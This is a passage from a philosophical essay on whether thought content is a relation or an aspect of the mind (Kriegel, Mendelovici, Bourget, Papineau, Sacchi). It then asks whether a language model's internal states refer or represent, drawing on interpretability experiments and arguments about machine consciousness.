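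Kriegel combines the last two replies. He compares truth to a bridge, with a thought as one of the things it joins. A true thought connects Ann to the world because it is true, not simply because it is a thought. Aboutness only has to set the conditions under which the thought *would* be true. This seems right, but it leaves open how a non-relational feature sets one condition and not another. Kriegel appeals to Charles Siewert's observation that we can assess an experience for accuracy just by considering how things seem to the person. If it looks to Ann as if something X-shaped is in a certain place, she is right if something X-shaped is there. That is good evidence that experiences have such conditions, but it does not explain how a feature of Ann's mind could concern the shape of something else.

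Mendelovici does offer an explanation. On her *matching theory*, a content is true if something distinct from it has its superficial character. If C is a content and S is its superficial character, then:

True(C) ↔ ∃x(x ≠ C ∧ S(x))

A fact could match a content in superficial character without being mental, just as a plaster cast can match a foot in shape without being made of flesh. Bourget grants that this fits how we naturally think about truth, as the world being *like* what we think.

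His first objection is that the theory makes too many contents true. Suppose Ann and Ben, in different empty rooms, both hallucinate a red ball.

1. Ann's content has superficial character S.
2. Ben's content is of the same type, so it also has S.
3. The two contents are distinct.
4. So something distinct from Ann's content has S, and her content is true. By the same reasoning, so is Ben's.

Mendelovici explains truth by matching, so she needs to prevent two hallucinations from making each other true. She could require the matching item to be non-mental, but then nobody could have a true thought about a mental state. She could instead require a mental match for contents about mental states and a non-mental match for all others. Bourget replies that this does not cover mixed contents, such as the content that an experience caused a movement. The requirement also seems circular, because being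 about a mental state appears to involve referring to one, or at least purporting to, and Mendelovici explains reference by matching as well.

Adding "non-mental" to the superficial character would not help. If a mental content can have that feature, Ben's content has it and still matches Ann's. If a mental content cannot have it, Ann's content lacks it too. The requirement therefore has to come from outside the content.

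Mendelovici thinks that much of what makes our contents true or false comes from outside them. On her view, contents have truth conditions mostly because we *accept* certain criteria for their truth, and most of us accept matching as the criterion for perception. We might also require that whatever matches the content not be mental. The dialogue raises the worry that to adopt a criterion, we must already be able to refer to the things it mentions. Its answer is that we can refer directly to our own contents and their features because we are acquainted with them, and we can work outwards from there. Accepting a criterion need not be a conscious act and may be only a disposition.

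This makes the theory more flexible, but it fits some experiences badly. A dog that jumps at a shadow seems to have got something wrong, yet it is not obvious that the dog accepts any criterion, even as a disposition. Its readiness to jump could count as accepting one, but then the dog's behaviour, not the character of its experience, does much to determine what would make the experience true.

Bourget's second objection is that we cannot apply the matching theory to even one case. When he attends to what his experience represents, he finds a way the world could be, with a red ball in it. Mendelovici holds that this is really an aspect of his mind, and that some of its features also belong to facts outside the mind. But everything he finds seems non-mental, so he does not know which features to keep when he reinterprets it. He compares this to being told that winter tyres are a kind of beverage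 and trying to work out what kind.

This objection is not decisive if it rests only on what we can imagine, since many people cannot imagine how heat could be the motion of molecules, and it is. The objection is stronger when we ask what the shared feature is supposed to be. When Ann experiences a round ball, the shared feature might be roundness. But then an aspect of Ann's mind is round, and we are back with Moore's blue bead, which has a colour but is not aware of one. If it is instead some "roundish" feature that an experience can have without being round, then the matching theory requires the ball to have that feature too, and we have no idea what it would mean for a ball to have it. This was less of a problem for Sellars, who said only that impressions resemble and differ from each other in a pattern *like* that of shapes. But we cannot work out from that likeness alone which impression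 a given ball makes true.

None of this shows that Kriegel or Mendelovici is wrong about what contents are. We expect contents both to be what we have in mind when we reason and act and to set conditions on the world. Mendelovici distinguishes these two roles and thinks that something could play the first without the second. Her position is consistent and doesn't depend on the matching theory. But anyone who adopts it without another theory of truth has to accept that Ann could think of a red ball without there being any fact about what would make her thought true.

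### Sharing a content

If the content of Ann's thought is an aspect of her mind, Ben cannot have that very content. Yet people often believe the same thing or disagree about it. Gottlob Frege made this objection to *psychologism*, the attempt to explain logic and meaning in terms of people's mental states. *Is Psychologism Unavoidable* (Sacchi, 2024) describes how psychologism about the mind has returned in more radical forms, which their supporters think are immune to the old criticisms.

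In the dialogue, the aspect view's defender accepts that each person's contents are private, but says that different people's contents can belong to the same *type*. This deals with the simplest cases. Two couples can dance the same waltz although neither dances the other's steps, and nobody finds this mysterious. Appealing to types also does not reintroduce a relation to something abstract, unless every likeness between two things does. Two cups belong to the same type, but being a cup does not consist in being aware of that type.

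However, two people can have thoughts of the same type without believing the same thing. If Barry and Harry each think "I am hungry", each has a thought about himself. For the same reason, they do not disagree if Barry thinks "I am hungry" while Harry thinks "I am not hungry". So the aspect view has to say what a thought is about as well as what type it belongs to.

Kriegel faces this problem in a case where Ann and her exact duplicate on another planet each think of their own mother. He holds that the two are in the same representational state, and that each thought concerns a particular woman because it contains a hidden element that works like "I" or "this", picking out different people for different thinkers. He admits that if the environment did help determine what kind of intentional state someone is in, adverbialism could not be true of that state.

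Thoughts about Sherlock Holmes are harder to treat in this way. Ann's thought of Holmes may be more like Clara's thought of a detective she invented herself than like Ben's thought of Holmes, although only Ann and Ben are thinking of the same detective. Kriegel could say that Ben's thought is of Holmes because of its history, but that this history is not part of its content in the sense he cares about. That would leave his theory intact, but thinking Holmes-wise would then not be quite what we ordinarily mean by thinking of Holmes.

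### Whether "Bigfoot-wise" is more than a new name

A theory that aims to replace a common-sense view must not depend on that view to be intelligible. Sacchi (2021), in *Is so-called Phenomenal Intentionality Real Intentionality?*, reports an objection to adverbialism along these lines from Casey Woodling. People learn what it is to think about Bigfoot before they learn the phrase "Bigfoot-wise". If we can understand the phrase only as "in the way people think when they think about Bigfoot", adverbialism is not an alternative to thinking of things as objects.

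Kriegel partly anticipates the complaint. He admits that being directed at something without being related to it is somewhat mystifying. His best explanation is that this directedness is the property a floating soul has when it has experiences of camels. This identifies the property by example, but the example already uses the words "of camels", which express the directedness he is trying to explain.

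Still, the order in which we learn words need not match the nature of what they describe. We call a smell lemony because we know it from lemons, but a cleaning product can have a lemony smell that does not consist in a relation to lemons. So Woodling's objection does not show that thinking of Bigfoot is a relation, though it does show that the adverb explains very little, because anyone puzzled about how a thought can be about Bigfoot will be just as puzzled about how it can be Bigfoot-wise. Kriegel has to rest the explanation on phenomenal character, so it is only as good as the argument that what it is like to have a thought makes the thought about something.

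Adverbialism may also be the relational theory in other words. If thinking Bigfoot-wise means *instantiating* a psychological type, then the adverbialist account involves a person, a type and something that links them. Bourget's relational theory seems to have the same structure, with a complex of properties in place of the type and representing in place of instantiating.

Some adverbialists answer by treating a thought as an event, something that the mind does, and the adverb as describing that event:

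∃e(Thinking(e) ∧ Subject(e, Ann) ∧ Bigfoot-wise(e))

The formula relates Ann to her own thinking, as a dancer is related to her dancing, but has no place for an object of the thinking. To avoid the many-property problem, a defender can say that different adverbs apply to different parts of the event.

Even without events, the two theories would not be the same. We can say that a ball instantiates roundness, but this does not make being round a relation like being taller than someone. The theories also disagree about which properties are involved. For Bourget, Ann is related to redness, a property that balls might have and that does not depend on her. For Kriegel, she has a thought with a property that only mental states have. If there were no minds, Bourget's contents could still exist, but Kriegel's could not. The disagreement is real, though it is hard to think of any experience that would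 favor one side over the other.

### Experience without aboutness

Bourget, Kriegel and Mendelovici all assume that what an experience is like is enough to make it about something, but Papineau rejects this. He agrees with Kriegel that what Ann's experience is like is a property she has in herself, but he thinks that sensory experience is not *essentially* representational. Ann's experience represents a red ball only because of how experiences of that kind are connected with the world. If those connections had been different, exactly the same experience could have represented something else or nothing, just as Kriegel's printed word could have.

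Papineau can also account for the apples on the screen. Ann's brain has long used such experiences to keep track of objects by the time the operator presses the button, so she naturally takes a change in her experience for a change in the world. This explains why her experience seems directed at the screen without making that direction part of the experience's nature. The floating soul is more awkward for him. Its experiences are just like Ann's but are not connected to anything, so he must say that when it seems to see a camel, its experience is not about a camel. Kriegel finds this close to absurd. Yet our confidence that the soul is thinking of camels may come from imagining ourselves in its place, with our own history of dealing with animals.

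One disadvantage of Papineau's view is that he has to reject Pautz's claim that nobody could say what it is to experience a moving orange without mentioning its shape. But he can answer the question of truth more easily than Mendelovici can. On his view, connections with the world determine what would make Ann's experience accurate, so nothing in her mind has to share a feature with a ball.

Sacchi argues instead that what philosophers call phenomenal intentionality is not intentionality. She holds that a property counts as intentionality only if it has two features. A state with that property can be about something that does not exist, and it must present what it is about in a particular way, as when someone thinks of Venus as Hesperus or as Phosphorus. She argues that phenomenal intentionality, whether relational or not, only appears to have these features.

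For relational versions, part of the reason is that if experience relates Ann to something, that thing exists, so the experience is not directed at something that does not exist. Also, when two experiences differ in what they are like, such theories usually say that they relate her to different things, so the experiences do not present one thing in two ways. Sacchi reaches the same verdict on adverbialism. She objects, in a point she connects to Woodling's objection, that if a state has no object in any sense, it is hard to see what it could present in one way rather than another.

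A defender of either theory can again distinguish what a state is about from what makes it about that thing. Sacchi anticipates a related reply, that a state need only have a content that we can assess for accuracy. She answers that supporters of this reply must show that a state can have such a content without already being about something in the ordinary sense. That is a fair demand, and it is harder for Mendelovici to meet than for Bourget, because Mendelovici thinks that a state can have a content without having truth conditions.

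Sacchi holds that consciousness and intentionality are distinct, though she does not think consciousness is irrelevant to intentionality. Voltolini, whose criticism she regards as parallel to her own, goes further in *Troubles with Phenomenal Intentionality*. He argues that explaining intentionality by consciousness requires intentionality to be a monadic property, and that attempts to do so fail, so philosophers should try another approach. If he is right about that requirement, Bourget's combination of views is impossible. But Bourget holds that what an experience is like is itself relational, and someone who accepts that need not treat intentionality as monadic.

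## Whether the accounts can apply to artificial systems

If consciousness and intentionality are distinct, as Sacchi holds, something might have one without the other. We should therefore ask separately whether an artificial system's states are about anything and whether they are conscious. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) thinks that even a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70, though he does not suggest that it feels cold.

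A language model is a network of simple units trained to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a very large collection of text. Suppose Ann types the opening of a story about a dragon that lives under a hill, and the model adds that the dragon was asleep on its gold. Some pattern of activity in the network, D, led it to write about a dragon and not a bear. The accounts of content disagree about what would make D about a dragon.

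| Account | What D needs | Must the model be conscious? |
|---|---|---|
| Naive view | Suitable links to real dragons, of which there are none | Not for every kind of state |
| Abstract contents view, explained by tracking | The right causes, effects or function | No |
| Abstract contents view, with a basic relation | An experience that relates the model to properties such as being a dragon | Yes |
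| Aspect view | A conscious character that makes D represent dragon-wise | Yes |

The accounts in the last two rows require consciousness because their defenders think that original intentionality comes from experience. An account can treat content as a relation or as a feature of the state without requiring consciousness. Chalmers, for example, describes the goals and models of AI systems as "generalized" attitudes to propositions, which he defines so that a system can have them without having a mind. Schwitzgebel similarly proposes the term "belief*" for belief without any commitment to a conscious aspect.

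### Whether a model's words refer

The naive view has no dragons to appeal to, so a fairer starting case is a model that writes about a real person. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, consider the objection that a model has been trained only on strings of symbols, and that strings alone do not determine what they stand for. They imagine Luke, a student who has read one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which says that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, though it was Gödel who did. When Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he still says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same words in the sand, they would not be saying anything about anyone.

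Luke has never met Peano, and his only substantial belief about him is false. But unlike the ants, he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. A model trained on the same sentence also got the name from that community. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a model's isolation from the world is not a good reason to deny that its words refer. They do not claim to have shown that the words do refer, because it is unclear whether a model belongs to the community as Luke does.

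They also imagine Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through text on a screen. Most people would accept that Izzy can refer to Peano. But Izzy can want things, such as to get out, so the example removes only one of the differences between Luke and a model.

Another difference is that Luke intends to use the name as other people do. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) appeals to Saul Kripke's view that speakers need such an intention to borrow a name from others. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention could be very undemanding, since small children can refer to things without a clear idea of a linguistic community. They leave open whether a model can have even an undemanding intention. If the intention is necessary, we can't explain how a model's states could be about things by starting from its words, because the model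 would first need an intention, which is already about something.

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that the names a model produces are connected to human chains of communication, but argues that the output can still have meaning derivatively, through the intentions behind the model's design.

The word "dragon" traces back to storytellers, not to dragons. As with Sherlock Holmes, this history can help explain why Ann and the model are writing about the same sort of creature, but it does not give either of them a dragon to be related to. The model may also give the dragon a name that nobody has used before. In *Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) examine the view that models are like libraries or printing presses, which pass on content that people created. They defend this view up to a point but argue that it fails when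 a model uses a new name to refer to something, since there is no earlier human use from which the name could inherit its reference.

Words can be about dragons even if whatever produces them has no thoughts. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this objection to an argument by Grindrod, who holds that language models produce words by using a mapping between their internal states and the world. On Ruth Millikan's theory of language, producing words this way would be enough to make them about the world. It would not show that the model has any mental properties.

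### Causes and functions

A tracking theorist asks about D itself. Chalmers observes that most theories of this kind rely on *information*, *use* or both. By the information standard, a state represents cats if cats normally cause it. By the use standard, it represents cats if it leads the system to deal with them, for instance by looking for them or talking about them. D might meet both standards for the *word* "dragon", but it is harder to explain how it could represent anything besides words.

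Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, think that to represent something, a state needs a causal connection with it and a history that makes it possible for the state to be wrong. They argue that the causal connection can be indirect. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have learned of it from others. A language model learns from what people have written, so it can be connected to things in the same indirect way.

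It is harder to explain how the model could be wrong about the world. If its only function is to predict the next word, it can only be wrong about text. But many models then go through further training, in which people rank their answers, partly by how truthful they are, and the kinds of answers people prefer are rewarded. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this gives a model the function of producing true statements, so that a false one counts as a misrepresentation.

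However, people can reward only what they *believe* to be true. If everyone who ranked the answers believed in the planet Vulcan, they would reward the model for saying that Vulcan exists. Its function might then be to say what they believe. One could reply that they were instructed to reward truth, and that this instruction sets the standard. But then the standard depends on what somebody intended, and the model's content begins to look derived.

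Ann's story raises a further problem, because it isn't meant to be true. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a prompt can sometimes set a standard of its own, and that a model can represent the pieces and positions of a game whose rules it has learned. Perhaps a story sets a standard too. If Ann has written that the dragon is green, and the model later describes its blue scales for no reason, the model has made a mistake about the story. To explain how D could be of a *dragon*, a tracking theorist could also treat dragons as Bourget treats unicorns, as a combination of simpler properties. Wings, scales and fires are real, and people have written about them.

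CLIP is a system trained to match pictures with captions. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that, even though it learns from pictures, its states do not represent the world in the sense the theory requires, because matching pictures with captions does not give it the function of being accurate about the world.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) apply several theories of representation to language models, including ones based on information, causes and function. They conclude that the models have internal representations, but that the evidence is inconclusive about whether the models have the dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. Coelho Mollo and Millière also limit their claim to representation, and say that having states about the world is probably not enough for understanding.

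### Finding and changing what a model represents

Researchers can examine D much more closely than one of Ann's thoughts, because they can record and change the activity of every unit in the network. Chalmers discusses several experiments of this kind. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues studied a network trained on records of moves in Othello, a board game with black and white pieces. The network had no built-in knowledge of the board or the rules. Li and colleagues trained a second, simpler program, called a *probe*, to work out from the network's activity which piece was on each square. Researchers can then alter the activity so that it corresponds to a white piece on a square that has a black one, and the network's moves then suit the altered board.

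In 2024 Templeton and colleagues studied Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. They trained another network to describe the model's activity using 34 million units, of which only about 100 are active at a time. Just under half of the units seemed to correspond to something people could understand, though Claude itself did the interpreting. One unit responded especially to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it, though other bridges could activate it too. When the researchers amplified the corresponding activity, the model kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge.

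If researchers amplified D and the model began to write only about dragons, that would be good evidence that D has something to do with dragons. But we still would not know whether D is a relation to the property of being a dragon or a way of representing with no relatum. The experiment would show what causes D and what D causes, and both sides can accept those facts. Similarly, a surgeon who could make Ann think of dragons by stimulating part of her brain would not learn from this whether her thought was a relation.

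A version of the many-property problem arises for a model that writes about a green dragon and a red knight. Feng and Steinhardt found in 2023 that when a network connects two items, such as the name "Greg" and the country where Greg lives, the patterns for those items share a value in one part of the network's activity. This gives adverbialists an example of how parts of a state can belong together without an object to join them. Mary's sensing of red and her sensing of a square might go together similarly. But the shared value could equally be how a system comes to be related to one proposition and not another, so a relational theorist can accept the example too.

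In an experiment that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe, Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3, an earlier language model, some colour words with the numbers computers use to specify those colours, then asked for the numbers for other colour words. GPT-3 did well, which suggests that its states for colour words resemble and differ from each other much as the colours do. Sellars said something similar about our impressions of colours. But matching patterns are easy to find, and Coelho Mollo and Millière agree with most philosophers that a match alone does not make one thing represent another.

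Such results also do not show that a model is conscious. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) treats its findings as possible evidence of *access consciousness*, meaning that information is available for reasoning and report, but not as evidence about whether there is anything it is like to be a model.

### Whether the content is only derived

Defenders of phenomenal intentionality have mostly written about people, but their view suggests a simple argument about machines:

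1. All original intentionality comes from conscious experience.
2. The model is not conscious.
3. So if D is of a dragon, its content is derived.

Pautz and Kriegel could both accept this argument, although they disagree about whether experience is a relation.

The conclusion allows D to have content, but whether it has any depends on how unconscious states derive their content. Searle thinks they derive it by being dispositions to have conscious states. If so, D has none, because it does not dispose the model to have conscious states. On Kriegel's later theory, D is of a dragon if an ideal interpreter, who knows everything about D's causes and effects, would say that it is. Such an interpreter might well say so.

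One argument for the first premise is that only consciousness can make content determinate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of rabbits and *undetached rabbit parts*. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts, so it is hard to see how causes or behaviour could make Ann's thought about one and not the other. Several philosophers argue that what it is like to have the thought determines which one it is about. If so, nothing would determine whether an unconscious model's state is about a dragon or about undetached dragon parts.

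This argument requires that thinking of rabbits feel different from thinking of their undetached parts, which many philosophers doubt. It also has a consequence that is hard to accept, because if Ann's thought is determinate and no physical fact makes it so, then her consciousness is not physical. Someone who believes that consciousness is physical will expect some physical fact to determine what Ann is thinking of, and may hope for a similar fact about the model.

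The main objection to the first premise is that many intentional states are not conscious. Piccinini, in *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality*, regards this as obvious and thinks we should explain unconscious intentionality first, in terms of internal representations and their functions. In the comments on his article, Mendelovici distinguishes the "hard" problem of explaining the aboutness we notice in our own thoughts and experiences from "easy" problems, such as explaining the kind of representation that brain scientists study. That aboutness may turn out to be the same thing as this kind of representation, but she thinks Piccinini needs to argue that it is.

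Bourget offers another reply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that the low-level systems in our brains do not seem to be about anything when we consider them apart from the organisms they belong to. If that shows that their content depends on a conscious person, then D lacks this source of content because it does not belong to one. But removing part of a brain also cuts it off from its usual causes and effects. A tracking theorist would expect it to lose its content for that reason, but the model still has its causes and effects.

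Critics usually object that we do not know whether the second premise is true. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of models that act as agents, treats the question of consciousness as open.

Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, argues that current models are not conscious. He requires a scientific theory of consciousness to be falsifiable and non-trivial. A language model is close to other systems that would match its output for every input, such as an enormous table with a reply to every possible message. Hoel argues that no such theory could count these systems as conscious, and he uses this to rule out consciousness in current models. Theories that require continual learning do meet his standards, but he notes that current models do not learn continually.

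This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants a scientific theory on which current models are conscious. But a system might be conscious even if no such theory could show that it is. The argument would also not apply to a model that learned continually.

Turner (2020), in *The Cognitive Phenomenology Argument for Disembodied AI Consciousness*, argues that there is an experience of thinking that does not depend on sensory experience. If he is right, the lack of senses in a model trained only on text does not rule out consciousness, so it is not enough to defend the second premise. The aspect view could then allow a system to think consciously of a dragon without having seen a picture of one, provided it had the right kind of experience.

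### Brains and chips as determinates

The second premise would be more secure if only living things could be conscious, but Stephen Yablo's 1992 proposal gives some reason to doubt that only they can. Ducasse treated sensing blue as a determinate of sensing, and Yablo uses the same idea to connect mental states with physical ones. He suggests that pain, for example, is a determinable, and that having certain nerve fibres fire is one of its determinates. The firing is then a specific way of being in pain, as scarlet is a specific way of being red, and an octopus might be in pain in some other way.

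A determinate guarantees its determinable but not the reverse, so the comparison explains how a physical state could guarantee a mental state that can also occur without it. The comparison may also help explain how mental states have effects. In Yablo's example, Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at red things, pecks at a scarlet patch. She pecks because it is red and also because it is scarlet, and neither explanation rules out the other. Similarly, Ann may wince both because she is in pain and because certain nerve fibres are firing.

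If thinking of a dragon is also a determinable, it might have one determinate in Ann's brain and another in a computer chip, since a determinate need not be biological. But it does not follow that D is a determinate of thinking of a dragon, just as green's being a colour does not make it a way of being red. We can see that scarlet is a way of being red by looking at it, but we have no comparable way to tell whether a pattern of activity in a chip is a way of thinking.

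The proposal also leaves open whether thinking of a dragon is a relation, because relations can have determinates too. Brains and chips might provide different specific ways of standing in a relation to the property of being a dragon, or different ways of thinking dragon-wise.

Critics object that a pain seems fully specified by how it feels, leaving nothing for a physical state to make more specific. Jessica Wilson replies that a pain may have a physical dimension as well as dimensions of feeling, much as a colour has brightness and saturation as well as hue. Two pains could then feel exactly alike but be different determinates because they differ physically.

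Given her reply, it matters how we describe the physical dimension. Eric Funkhouser holds that properties of the same kind must have the same dimensions. If the physical dimension of pain concerns what nerve cells are doing, then no state of a chip could be pain, because a chip has no nerve cells. If it concerns what the parts of a system are doing, whatever they are made of, a chip might qualify. We cannot settle which description is right just by comparing pain with colour, so the proposal allows for conscious machines but gives us no reason to think any exist.

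A more recent proposal reverses Yablo's by treating physical properties as the determinables. On this view, felt qualities, such as the painfulness of a particular migraine, help make physical properties fully specific. We could not learn what felt quality D had from a complete physical description of it, just as we cannot learn whether a figure is isosceles from knowing only that it is a triangle. If such qualities occur only in brains, D has none. If they occur throughout nature, D has one, but that quality need not be conscious or have anything to do with dragons.
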